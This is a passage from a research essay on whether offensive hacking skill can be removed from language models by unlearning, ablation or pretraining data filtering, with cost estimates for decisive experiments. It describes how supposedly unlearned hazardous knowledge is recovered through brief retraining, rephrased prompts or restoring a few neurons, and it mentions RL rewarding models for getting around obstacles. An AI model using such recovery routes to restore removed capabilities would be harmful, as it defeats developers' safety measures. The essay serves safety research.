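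The largest open models are better stand-ins, at least for vulnerability discovery. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and found that AI agents could discover, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help before the restricted models of 2026 appeared. Open-weight models later reached comparable autonomy in discovery and confirmation. A transfer study on one of these models would be better evidence about frontier models than any number of studies on 8B models, but it would also cost far more. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on Pro's reinforcement learning alone, and a matrix needs at least four runs.

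### Why transfer doesn't settle the cost of removal

Even a perfect matrix from a frontier model wouldn't establish the removal claim, because a developer may be able to remove hacking without affecting the skills it shares with coding. Suppose a model solves a coding task with probability s·k and an exploit task with probability s·h, where s represents a shared skill, such as tracing what a program will do with an input, and k and h represent the additional skills needed for coding and exploits respectively. With s = 0.5 and h = 0.6, the model solves 30% of exploit tasks. If coding practice raises s to 0.8, the exploit score rises to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, a gain of 18 percentage points without any exploit practice.

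If the developer then finds a way to cut h to 0.12, the exploit score drops to 0.8 × 0.12, or about 10%, a fifth of what it was. The coding score stays the same because it doesn't depend on h. Transfer is strong in this model, yet the developer can reduce the exploit skill without losing any coding skill.

Weak transfer doesn't refute the removal claim either. If s is already close to 1, more coding practice can hardly raise it, so the exploit score barely changes even though exploits depend entirely on s. And if every known removal method works by lowering s, coding will get worse along with hacking. To find out whether a method can lower h without lowering s, someone has to try it on a trained model and measure how much coding suffers.

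## Can the skill be removed from a finished model?

Researchers have tried to remove dangerous material from trained models by unlearning and by ablation, which switches off parts of the network. Nearly all of these experiments target knowledge of biology or computer security rather than the ability to carry out an attack, so they provide limited evidence about hacking.

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an unlearning method that others still use for comparison. RMU works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next while it processes text. It needs a forget set of hazardous text, which Li and colleagues took from biology papers and from security documents on GitHub, and a retain set of ordinary text, which they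 took from Wikipedia.

The experimenter keeps an unaltered copy of the model, picks one layer, and draws a random direction u. On hazardous text, training moves the activations at that layer toward a point far out along u. The later layers then receive numbers that have nothing to do with the text, so they can't produce a sensible answer. On ordinary text, training holds the activations close to those of the unaltered copy. With the target as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives it, the loss that training tries to make small is

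L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over ordinary text

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

h(x) is the altered model's activations on text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's. The squared double bars denote squared distance. The number c sets how far the target lies from the origin, and α sets how heavily training penalizes changes on ordinary text. If α is too small, the whole model degrades, and if it is too large, the hazardous knowledge stays.

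An early version of the WMDP paper describes a variant called CUT, which has the same two parts but a less arbitrary target. CUT compares the original model's activations on two sentences, one that calls the model a novice in a hazardous subject and one that calls it an expert. It then trains only three layers, moving the activations on hazardous text in the direction from expert to novice.

### Scores before and after

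Li and colleagues tested CUT on two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a conversation test, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

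Guessing scores 25% on WMDP. Above that baseline, Zephyr kept (29.3 − 25) / (65.5 − 25) ≈ 11% of its biology score and none of its cybersecurity score, while Yi kept about 12% of its biology score and 20% of its cybersecurity score. Both models roughly met the target of a fifth from the invented example, but their MMLU scores fell by 1.5 points for Zephyr and 3.9 for Yi. Since CUT removed both subjects at once, removing cybersecurity alone would probably have lowered MMLU scores less.

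Taken at face value, these scores are evidence against the removal claim for hazardous *knowledge* in two models that could barely hack. They provide little evidence about hacking skill in a strong coding model, because neither general test includes debugging or long programming projects.

The other methods Li and colleagues tested did much worse than CUT. One, SSD, lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 17 points and still left its biology score at 55.2%.

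### Damage to neighboring subjects

CUT left Zephyr's scores in college biology and college computer science mostly intact, but its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply. This barely shows up in the MMLU average, because if two subjects out of nearly 60 each fall by 30 points, an equally weighted average falls by only about one point.

The drop in the computer security score is direct evidence of entanglement, since the questions cover introductory material that any careful programmer might need. But it doesn't prove that removing the dangerous skill required losing the harmless material. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so almost nothing in the training protected computer security. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and security texts to protect those subjects, but CUT worked better without them, because training on text so close to the target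 tended to bring the unlearned knowledge back. If protecting the neighboring subject restores the dangerous one, the two probably overlap a good deal inside the network, or at least CUT can't separate them.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether sharing causes this kind of damage. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, 3.7% of it about biology. In five of the models, they steered what the model learned from biology articles into a small set of weights, for between a fifth of the training and all of it. The more they did this, the further the activations for biology moved from those for other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to all six models.

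For a fair comparison, the models were measured at the point where each had forgotten the same amount of biology, defined as a rise of 0.4 in its prediction loss. At that point, a model gives the correct next fragment of a biology text about a third less probability than it did before unlearning. Under RMU and one other method, the most entangled model lost about four times as much of its other knowledge as the most disentangled ones. Under the remaining method it lost 1.3 times as much, with overlapping margins of error. The texts and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the models' structure is the likely cause of the difference, although the steering may have changed other things about them too.

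This result supports both sides of the argument over the removal claim. Entanglement does make a skill harder to separate, as a developer would say. But the amount of entanglement depended on how Wybitul and colleagues trained the model, so when a skill is hard to separate from a finished model, the developer may be partly responsible, as Microsoft was with its browser. The models were tiny, though, and biology overlaps much less with the rest of Wikipedia than exploit development does with debugging.

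A developer may also be able to reduce entanglement during unlearning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a term to the loss that pushes the activations for unwanted text away from those for everything else. In a test on news articles, its measure of entanglement fell from 92.2 to 11.1 with no loss of performance on the material to keep. *FALCON* (2025) estimates how strongly the activations for the two kinds of text depend on each other at each layer, and unlearns at the layer where the dependence is weakest.

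Before anyone runs an unlearning method, an outsider could use measures like these to predict how hard a skill will be to remove, but more entanglement doesn't always mean harder removal. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that the entanglement of a piece of knowledge predicts whether it leaks after unlearning, but whether more entanglement means more or less leakage depends on the unlearning method.

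### Removed or only hidden?

Li and colleagues found some evidence that CUT really removed knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for text that would make Yi-34B answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded on the original model within 50 steps but had still not succeeded on the unlearned one after 2,500.

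Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that a probe can miss information that is still in the weights. An RMU model scrambles its activations when it processes hazardous text, so a probe can't find the answer in them, but the weights that stored the answer may be unchanged. Deeb and Roger cite work by Łucki and colleagues, among others, in which attacks on unlearned models succeeded. Those attacks would have failed if the information were gone.

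Their own test uses facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearn all the facts, retrain the model briefly on some of them, and test it on the rest. The retraining can't have taught the model the remaining facts, so any it now gets right must have been in the weights all along. They measure

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

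The rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including RMU, on facts the model had learned in pretraining. This result covers only unlearned models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, and the unlearned model would have kept (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25) ≈ 81% of what it knew beyond chance.

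Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning is more robust on facts added by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, so methods tested on invented facts may look better than they are. If skills behave the same way, a developer could remove exploit skill more easily when it came from late targeted training than when it grew out of pretraining, and the skill's origin would affect the removal claim after all. Nobody seems to have tested this on hacking.

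Knowledge that a model was made to forget can sometimes be recovered without retraining. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Microsoft Research's own account, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), explains that they changed the questions and used strategic prompts. Keeping the weights on a company's servers would not prevent this kind of recovery.

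*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on computer security. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, examined publicly available models that others had trained to forget the material behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it. The figures below come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, about what guessing would produce. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

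They found two ways that models hide an answer. In some models, including those with the most impressive test scores, security text triggers a disruption in the calculations that follow. In others, the correct answer seems to form partway through the network, and the layers near the output suppress it. The changes can be very shallow. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to put some correct answers back in first place. The nine models that did poorly on the new test may have lost more of the knowledge, or may hide it in a way the test doesn't detect.

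These results support the durability claim, that a removed skill comes back after a little further training. They also weaken the case against the removal claim. CUT lowered WMDP scores and reduced MMLU scores by a few points, but if the knowledge was still there, that reduction came from hiding it, and deleting it might reduce MMLU scores more.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that training a model to give the right outputs isn't enough to remove a skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they gave each model some further training on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the other, because its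 weights still held some of the language.

A network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same oracle's outputs (a process called distillation), learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning the skill in the usual way and then distilling the result into a fresh network. The new network learns from the old one's outputs, so a skill the old one no longer displays mostly doesn't get passed on. In tests with three unlearning methods, the distilled models resisted relearning much better than models that had only gone through unlearning.

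The drawback is the cost of training a new network. Lee and colleagues' method UNDO saves some of it by damaging the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them:

new weights = (1 − α)·(unlearned weights) + α·β·(random noise)

UNDO adds noise to the model's weights, then repairs the damage through distillation. The noise can range from none, which leaves the model unchanged, to enough that the network starts again from random weights. More noise erases more of the hidden skill but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

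If training a frontier model costs $100 million, removing one skill would cost $60 million to $80 million, which is a serious objection. But developers already distill large models into the smaller ones that most people use, which are cheaper to run, and unlearning the skill in the large model first would add little to that expense.

UNDO is evidence against the durability claim as a general rule, though most of that evidence comes from very small models. Lee and colleagues report that it also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. However, distillation can't repair ordinary skills that unlearning has already damaged, because the new network will copy the damage.

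### Switching off parts of the network

Ablation tests entanglement more directly, by finding which parts of the network hacking depends on and checking whether ordinary work depends on them too. A tester switches off part of the network and measures how much performance drops on both kinds of task. As a control, the tester also switches off random parts of the same size.

The part can be a learned feature. Researchers find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns. These patterns are the features, and many correspond to recognizable topics. Earlier experimenters set the features for hazardous biology to a negative value whenever they became active, but this did worse than RMU. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the features only under certain conditions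 and reports that the model keeps more of its safe knowledge. This is modest evidence against the removal claim, again for multiple-choice biology.

Each neuron adds one fixed pattern to the activations, with a strength that depends on the text. Researchers turned from single neurons to learned features because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. If they did, switching off a neuron to remove hacking would also damage something unrelated.

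In late 2026 several groups argued that neurons are cleaner than this. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the number depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that neurons do as well as learned features at describing a model's behavior with few parts, and that about a hundred neurons can control one grammatical behavior.

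Only a small share of neurons seems to matter for any given piece of text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of one model's neurons, chosen separately for each text, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons and the smallest needs 37.9%, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many. The largest models, which are also the best at hacking, would therefore take the most work to map.

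Clean neurons make ablation more precise, but a neuron can have a single job that both hacking and harmless work require. Shone and Dunlap give an example from the open model Llama 3.1. One neuron adds the name "John" when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is clean, but switching it off would affect answers about both security and religion. A neuron that detects when a program writes past the end of a list would also be clean, and equally useful to debuggers and attackers.

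According to 凤凰网's report, Shone and Dunlap tried to remove 18 facts from a model and succeeded with 15, but they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons for each one. When they interfered with the neurons behind the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. A model that loses part of a skill may likewise offer a second-best technique, which is sometimes good enough for an attacker.

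Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses neurons whose function pretraining had already set. If cyber training does the same, exploit skill may consist largely of new connections between neurons that also serve ordinary programming. To remove the skill, a developer would then have to break those connections rather than delete neurons.

Sharing on that scale wouldn't establish the removal claim, because a developer might stop the exploits by switching off only the few neurons that debugging doesn't need. The late 2026 findings make it more practical to search for such neurons but don't show whether any exist.

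### Why facts are easier to test than skills

WMDP tests knowledge because knowledge is easy to score. Its cybersecurity questions cover tools, techniques and reading code, with a few very simple exploit tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since the model may lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. They expect a model with a low score to lack the knowledge it would need. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2024, but an agent can look up missing knowledge, for example by reading a tool's manual.

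A capable model can also use related knowledge it still has to infer facts that seem to have been removed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models could do this even when they held the related knowledge with low confidence. Hacking offers many opportunities for such inference, because an attacker can reason from how a program works to how it might fail. Removing a list of security facts could therefore leave offensive capability almost unchanged.

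A model that has become only slightly less reliable after unlearning can also seem to have lost a skill, because small errors add up over a long attack. A short multiple-choice exam would barely show the drop in reliability, so testers also need to give the model ordinary tasks that are as long as the attacks.

Deeb and Roger's method for telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge doesn't work on skills. They had to filter WMDP partly because some of its questions test skill, and training on one such question can improve a model's answers to others. If someone retrained an unlearned model on a few exploits and it then succeeded at others, the skill might have remained in the weights, or the model might have learned it again. To tell which, a tester would have to compare the model's progress with that of a similar model that never had the skill, as Lee and colleagues did with their oracle.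 For a frontier model, this would require another full training run.

Lee and colleagues' other experiment comes closest to removing a skill. They tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction, which overlap with them. The best method left 1.3% accuracy on the unwanted operations and 80% on the ones to keep, while RMU left 6.8% and 62%. So related skills can be separated to a considerable degree, and the apparent damage to the skills being kept differs by 18 points between the two methods. However, arithmetic in a model this small is very different from writing browser exploits.

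Some work on "skill unlearning" in agents leaves the model's weights unchanged. *OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store procedures as files. After an administrator revokes a procedure, the agent may rebuild it from old transcripts, archives or memory entries. Without a defense, this happened in all 88 attack scenarios. The paper's system cleans up these remaining traces and checks risky steps, which cut the rate to 11.4% without blocking harmless work. This safeguard has no bearing on whether a skill can be removed from the weights, but the results suggest that a developer who removed hacking from an agent's weights would also have to clear it from the agent's stored records.

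No published experiment seems to have tested the removal claim for hacking. Researchers could do so by making a strong open-weight coding model unlearn exploit development, with records of successful exploits as the forget set and records of debugging and patching as the retain set. They would then test the model on full exploit tasks and long engineering projects instead of multiple-choice questions. The retain set may matter most, since CUT worked worse when its retain set included harmless security text, because the hazardous knowledge came back. If training on ordinary debugging also restored exploit skill, whatever the unlearning method, that would be stronger evidence for inseparability than any result so far. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that works during training instead, and it leaves open the possibility that some capabilities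 are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

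## Can a model be trained so that it never acquires the skill?

Unlearning often leaves the targeted knowledge in the weights, where a little further training can bring it back. A model never trained on the dangerous material has no such knowledge to recover. Data filtering aims to produce such a model by leaving selected material out of the training data.

In a filtering experiment, a program scores every document for how closely it relates to the dangerous subject. The developer drops the documents that score above a threshold, or masks the flagged passages so that the model learns nothing from them. The developer then trains a model on the rest and compares it with a model of the same size and design trained for equally long on the original data.

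Filtering is the cleanest test of separability because it compares a model trained without the documents that teach the skill to a twin trained with them. A difference in coding between the twins should come from the missing documents or from chance, and training several pairs reduces the role of chance. Unlearning alters a finished network, so when it lowers the model's coding score, the cause may be the loss of the skill or damage done by the method.

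The filtered model needs replacement training text for what the filter removed. If that text happens to teach coding better than the original did, it will hide a real loss of coding ability caused by the filtering.

### Filtering out weapons-related biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge behind WMDP's biology questions, which is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a final phase. A weaker version sent the flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, which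 kept many of the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, far above chance, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a separate test, they hid the choices and compared the probability the model gave to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. Filtering caused no visible loss in unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

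The removal claim is false for this body of knowledge in models of this size. However, the models were weak, since O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the public WMDP biology test. The general tests included no long programming tasks, and the finding of no loss doesn't extend to harmless biology, where a loss would be most likely.

The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the protection lasted for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as with existing methods applied after training. Training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

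The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle is much smaller for hacking. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, training on a few hundred successful attempts at security exercises was enough to raise a model's score.

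Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, so they could still use what they read about the subject. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and text supplied in the prompt.

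O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if it has to search for dangerous information, because a person could run the same search. This is fair for a model that only answers questions. But an agent that looks up an attack technique and then carries out the attack replaces the attacker's skill as well as the search.

### A milder filter at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

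Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Above the 25% that guessing would score, the filtered model kept

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 67%

of its twin's dangerous score, far more than the fifth allowed in the earlier invented example. At the chosen threshold Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, prose or code. They measured code by how well the model predicted it, which isn't the same as being able to program. Overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect if the boundary between harmful and harmless science is blurred.

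One of their failures shows why a failed filter is unreliable evidence that a skill is inseparable. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and a large prompted model did best. But when they used it as a second check on the flagged documents, the resulting filter didn't lower the dangerous score, and even raised it slightly. Another filter on the same subject worked, so the problem was the classifier. If they had tried only the failed filter, weapons knowledge would have looked impossible to keep out.

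### Filtering single words

An article on the history of vaccines may contain one dangerous paragraph, but a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. This gave a better trade-off than document filtering between losing the unwanted ability and keeping the others, and the advantage over unfiltered training grew with model size. The ability was also harder to restore through further training, and the method worked even when the labels marking which tokens to remove were imperfect.

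The classifier in that work flags tokens about the dangerous subject, but the paper acknowledges that an ideal filter would flag the tokens that improve the dangerous capability. The two sets probably overlap a good deal for facts about viruses, but they may not for hacking. A lesson on how programs allocate memory isn't about hacking, for example, but could well make a model better at hacking.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

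A developer who wants to give vetted customers a model with the skill and everyone else a model without it would have to train two models with filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get both from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to each layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of this part of the layer is

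output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + m₃·module₃(x) + m₄·module₄(x)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads a text on cybersecurity, the core and the cybersecurity module both contribute to the prediction. Training then always adjusts the module, but adjusts the core only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Much of what the model learns about the subject therefore collects in the module, and the developer can delete it afterward.

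This way of steering what each part of a network learns is called gradient routing. Anthropic had already used a variant, selective gradient masking, to confine dual-use knowledge to a removable part of a model's weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any released model.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared models by compute ratio, the share of its training that an unfiltered model needed to predict a subject as well as the altered model does. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means the altered model predicts virology papers as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through training. GRAM with its modules off closely matched models trained on filtered data, and stayed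 near the unfiltered model on general text.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both GRAM and plain filtering, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as model size increased. They suspect that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which can be learned from any text, while large models learn more that can be learned only from specialist text. But they also note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to a government worried about attacks on hospitals.

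The experiment is weak evidence about hacking, even though cybersecurity was one of the four subjects. The cybersecurity texts were academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. Roland and colleagues illustrate what the model lost with a sentence about attacks that make an image or text classifier mislabel its input. All the ordinary code except Lisp stayed in the core training data. The scaling results give only an average for the removed subjects. Every score measures how well the models predict text, so nobody tested whether they could attack anything.

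Roland and colleagues' experiment with missing labels may matter more for hacking, because much of the text that teaches hacking has no security label. For example, a programmer who fixes a memory flaw often describes the change as a bug fix. The researchers hid the labels of half their data. Filtering treated the unlabeled half as harmless, and its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, close to no removal. GRAM let every module learn from unlabeled text and reached 0.60. The researchers think that once a module has specialized in a subject, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar texts, labeled or not.

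They removed the labels at random, whereas a real security filter would miss the texts that look most like ordinary programming. If the cybersecurity module absorbed those texts too, deleting it might also remove some debugging skill, and the size of that loss would directly measure how entangled the two skills are.

### Rebuilding hacking from ordinary programming

The main objection to filtering out hacking is that the skill isn't confined to a particular set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but that it has not reliably prevented tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can display without precise knowledge. Hacking fits neither description well, because it requires some precise knowledge but also the ability to trace what a program will do, which a model can practice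 on almost any code.

Biology is easier to filter out of training data than vulnerability discovery because a model can't work out from general principles which mutation made a virus spread through the air. Someone had to find that out by experiment, and only a limited number of papers report the result. A flaw in a program is in its code, which the attacker can often give to the model. When that happens, vulnerability discovery is much like O'Brien and colleagues' test in which the model was given the abstract and filtering gave no protection. An agent can also check a guess about a program by running it, while checking a guess about a virus requires a laboratory.

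Exploit development may be easier to filter out of training data, because getting past a modern system's protections takes specialized techniques that are described in a comparatively small literature. A model trained without that literature might still reinvent the techniques, as their human inventors once did, but would probably need more attempts and more computation.

The rise in exploit-writing from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it. Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training, which is different from filtering the pretraining text, and that text presumably included plenty about security.

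Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output. Chen and colleagues suggest using them to better identify which documents to filter out, but a tester could also apply them to a model's successful exploits to test the objection more directly. If the most influential documents were security write-ups, a filter would have a clear target. If they were compiler manuals and ordinary bug fixes, a filter strong enough to stop the exploits would have to remove much of what makes the model a good programmer.

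### Beam

Beam, an open-weight model built for coding and long tasks, comes closest to being a large model with hacking material filtered out of its training data. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company excluded "operational offensive-cyber content", including exploit collections, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods. It also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests.

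Irregular, which also built CyScenarioBench, supplied 50 private capture-the-flag challenges, of which 14 were easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and one expert. Beam worked without human help and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved 9 of the easy challenges and about half of the medium ones, but not the expert one. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges, on which the models tested solved between one and six each. Its total was therefore probably between 20 and 26, compared with 31 for the two best models. Reflection calls Beam's skill "competent but clearly bounded" and reports that it beat every other Western open model in the comparison.

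In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts on individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the long attack scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks.

This result doesn't settle whether the objection is right, because Reflection didn't train an otherwise identical model without the exclusion. If such a model would also have solved 24 challenges, excluding exploits and malware achieved nothing. If it would have solved 40, the exclusion removed a large part of the skill. Beam hacks about as well as its open rivals despite the exclusion, but that comparison can't distinguish these cases, because those models differ from Beam in size, data and training.

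It is also unclear how much material Reflection excluded. The report's discussion of filtering pretraining data mentions only duplicates, personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and describes filters for individual harms as future work. The exclusion may have applied only to later training, in which case the pretraining data could have included material about exploits. Beam's biology scores suggest that Reflection did not filter weapons-related subjects strictly. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 models, while the reference score for human experts was 31%.

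Most models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges. Beam missed 5 of the 14, yet it did better than most on the hard ones. Beam could have recognized the easy challenges as hacking and refused to do them. The exclusion itself could also explain the result, if the easy challenges depended on remembered tricks and the hard ones on reasoning. Or it could be chance, since each group had so few challenges. Reading the transcripts of the five failures would help decide between these explanations.

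Reinforcement learning may have taught Beam some of what the exclusion removed. The run produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection sorts these tasks into software engineering, terminal use, mathematics and science, competitive coding, web search, professional work and general tool use, with no category for security. But a terminal task can reward the model for getting around an obstacle even if no one labels the task as security practice, as Anthropic found with its login screens. A filter that covers only documents doesn't remove this source of skill. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training would preserve or erode the separation that GRAM creates.

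### A filtered-twin experiment for hacking

A decisive experiment needs at least three models that differ only in their training data. The first would be trained on the full dataset, the second on everything except security documents, and the third on everything except an equally large set of documents about a harmless branch of programming, such as graphics. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning on ordinary software engineering tasks, which the experimenters would first check for any that reward attacks.

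The experimenters would test each model on vulnerability discovery, exploit development and long engineering projects. They would run the hacking tests twice, once with security manuals and once without, because an attacker can supply the manuals. They would then give the filtered model increasing amounts of security training and record how quickly it matched the first model.

If the filtered model is far worse than the unfiltered one at developing exploits but equal at engineering, the removal claim is false for exploit development, even if vulnerability discovery hasn't changed. If the filtered model hacks as well as the unfiltered one, the filter was too narrow, and the experimenters should widen it step by step, for example to low-level systems programming. The claim would gain strong support if every filter wide enough to reduce hacking ability also reduced engineering ability by clearly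 more than removing the same amount of graphics material did.

Outsiders can estimate the cost of pretraining one such model from published sizes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. The estimates below assume an H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Model to copy | Active weights | Tokens | Operations | Processor-hours | Cost |
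| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roland and colleagues' largest | 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 16,000 | $47,000 |
| Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $7 million |

A university could afford the two smaller experiments, but models that small and lightly trained can hardly hack, so both twins would score near zero on exploits. The experiments could show little beyond whether a filter removes security knowledge.

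The hacking skill exists at Beam's scale, but pretraining is only part of the cost. Reflection used about 10,500 newer processors for four weeks of reinforcement learning. That is about 7 million processor-hours, which would cost at least $21 million at the same hourly price and bring the total for three models to about $84 million. A shorter course of reinforcement learning, at the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent, would reduce that total to roughly $29 million, not counting staff and failed runs. Developers of the largest closed models don't publish such figures, but each additional twin would cost about as much as training the original.

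A developer could pretrain one model without security documents, then train a copy of it on those documents. This would produce a filtered and an unfiltered version for little more than the cost of one pretraining run. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, models that received the sensitive material late performed much like models that had it from the start. Those models were small, and the result may not hold for a large one, so the developer would need to confirm it by fully pretraining at least one pair of intermediate-sized models, one with the documents and one without. The developer could also sell the copy, since companies already sell less restricted models to vetted security teams.

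## What does a developer gain from saying the skill is inseparable?

Only the developers of the largest closed models can run the decisive experiments on them, and they have money and legal liability at stake in the results. Company statements or news reports document some of their incentives, while others can only be inferred from what the claim of inseparability would be worth to them. Even a documented benefit doesn't show that a developer made the claim in order to get it.

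### Danger as advertising

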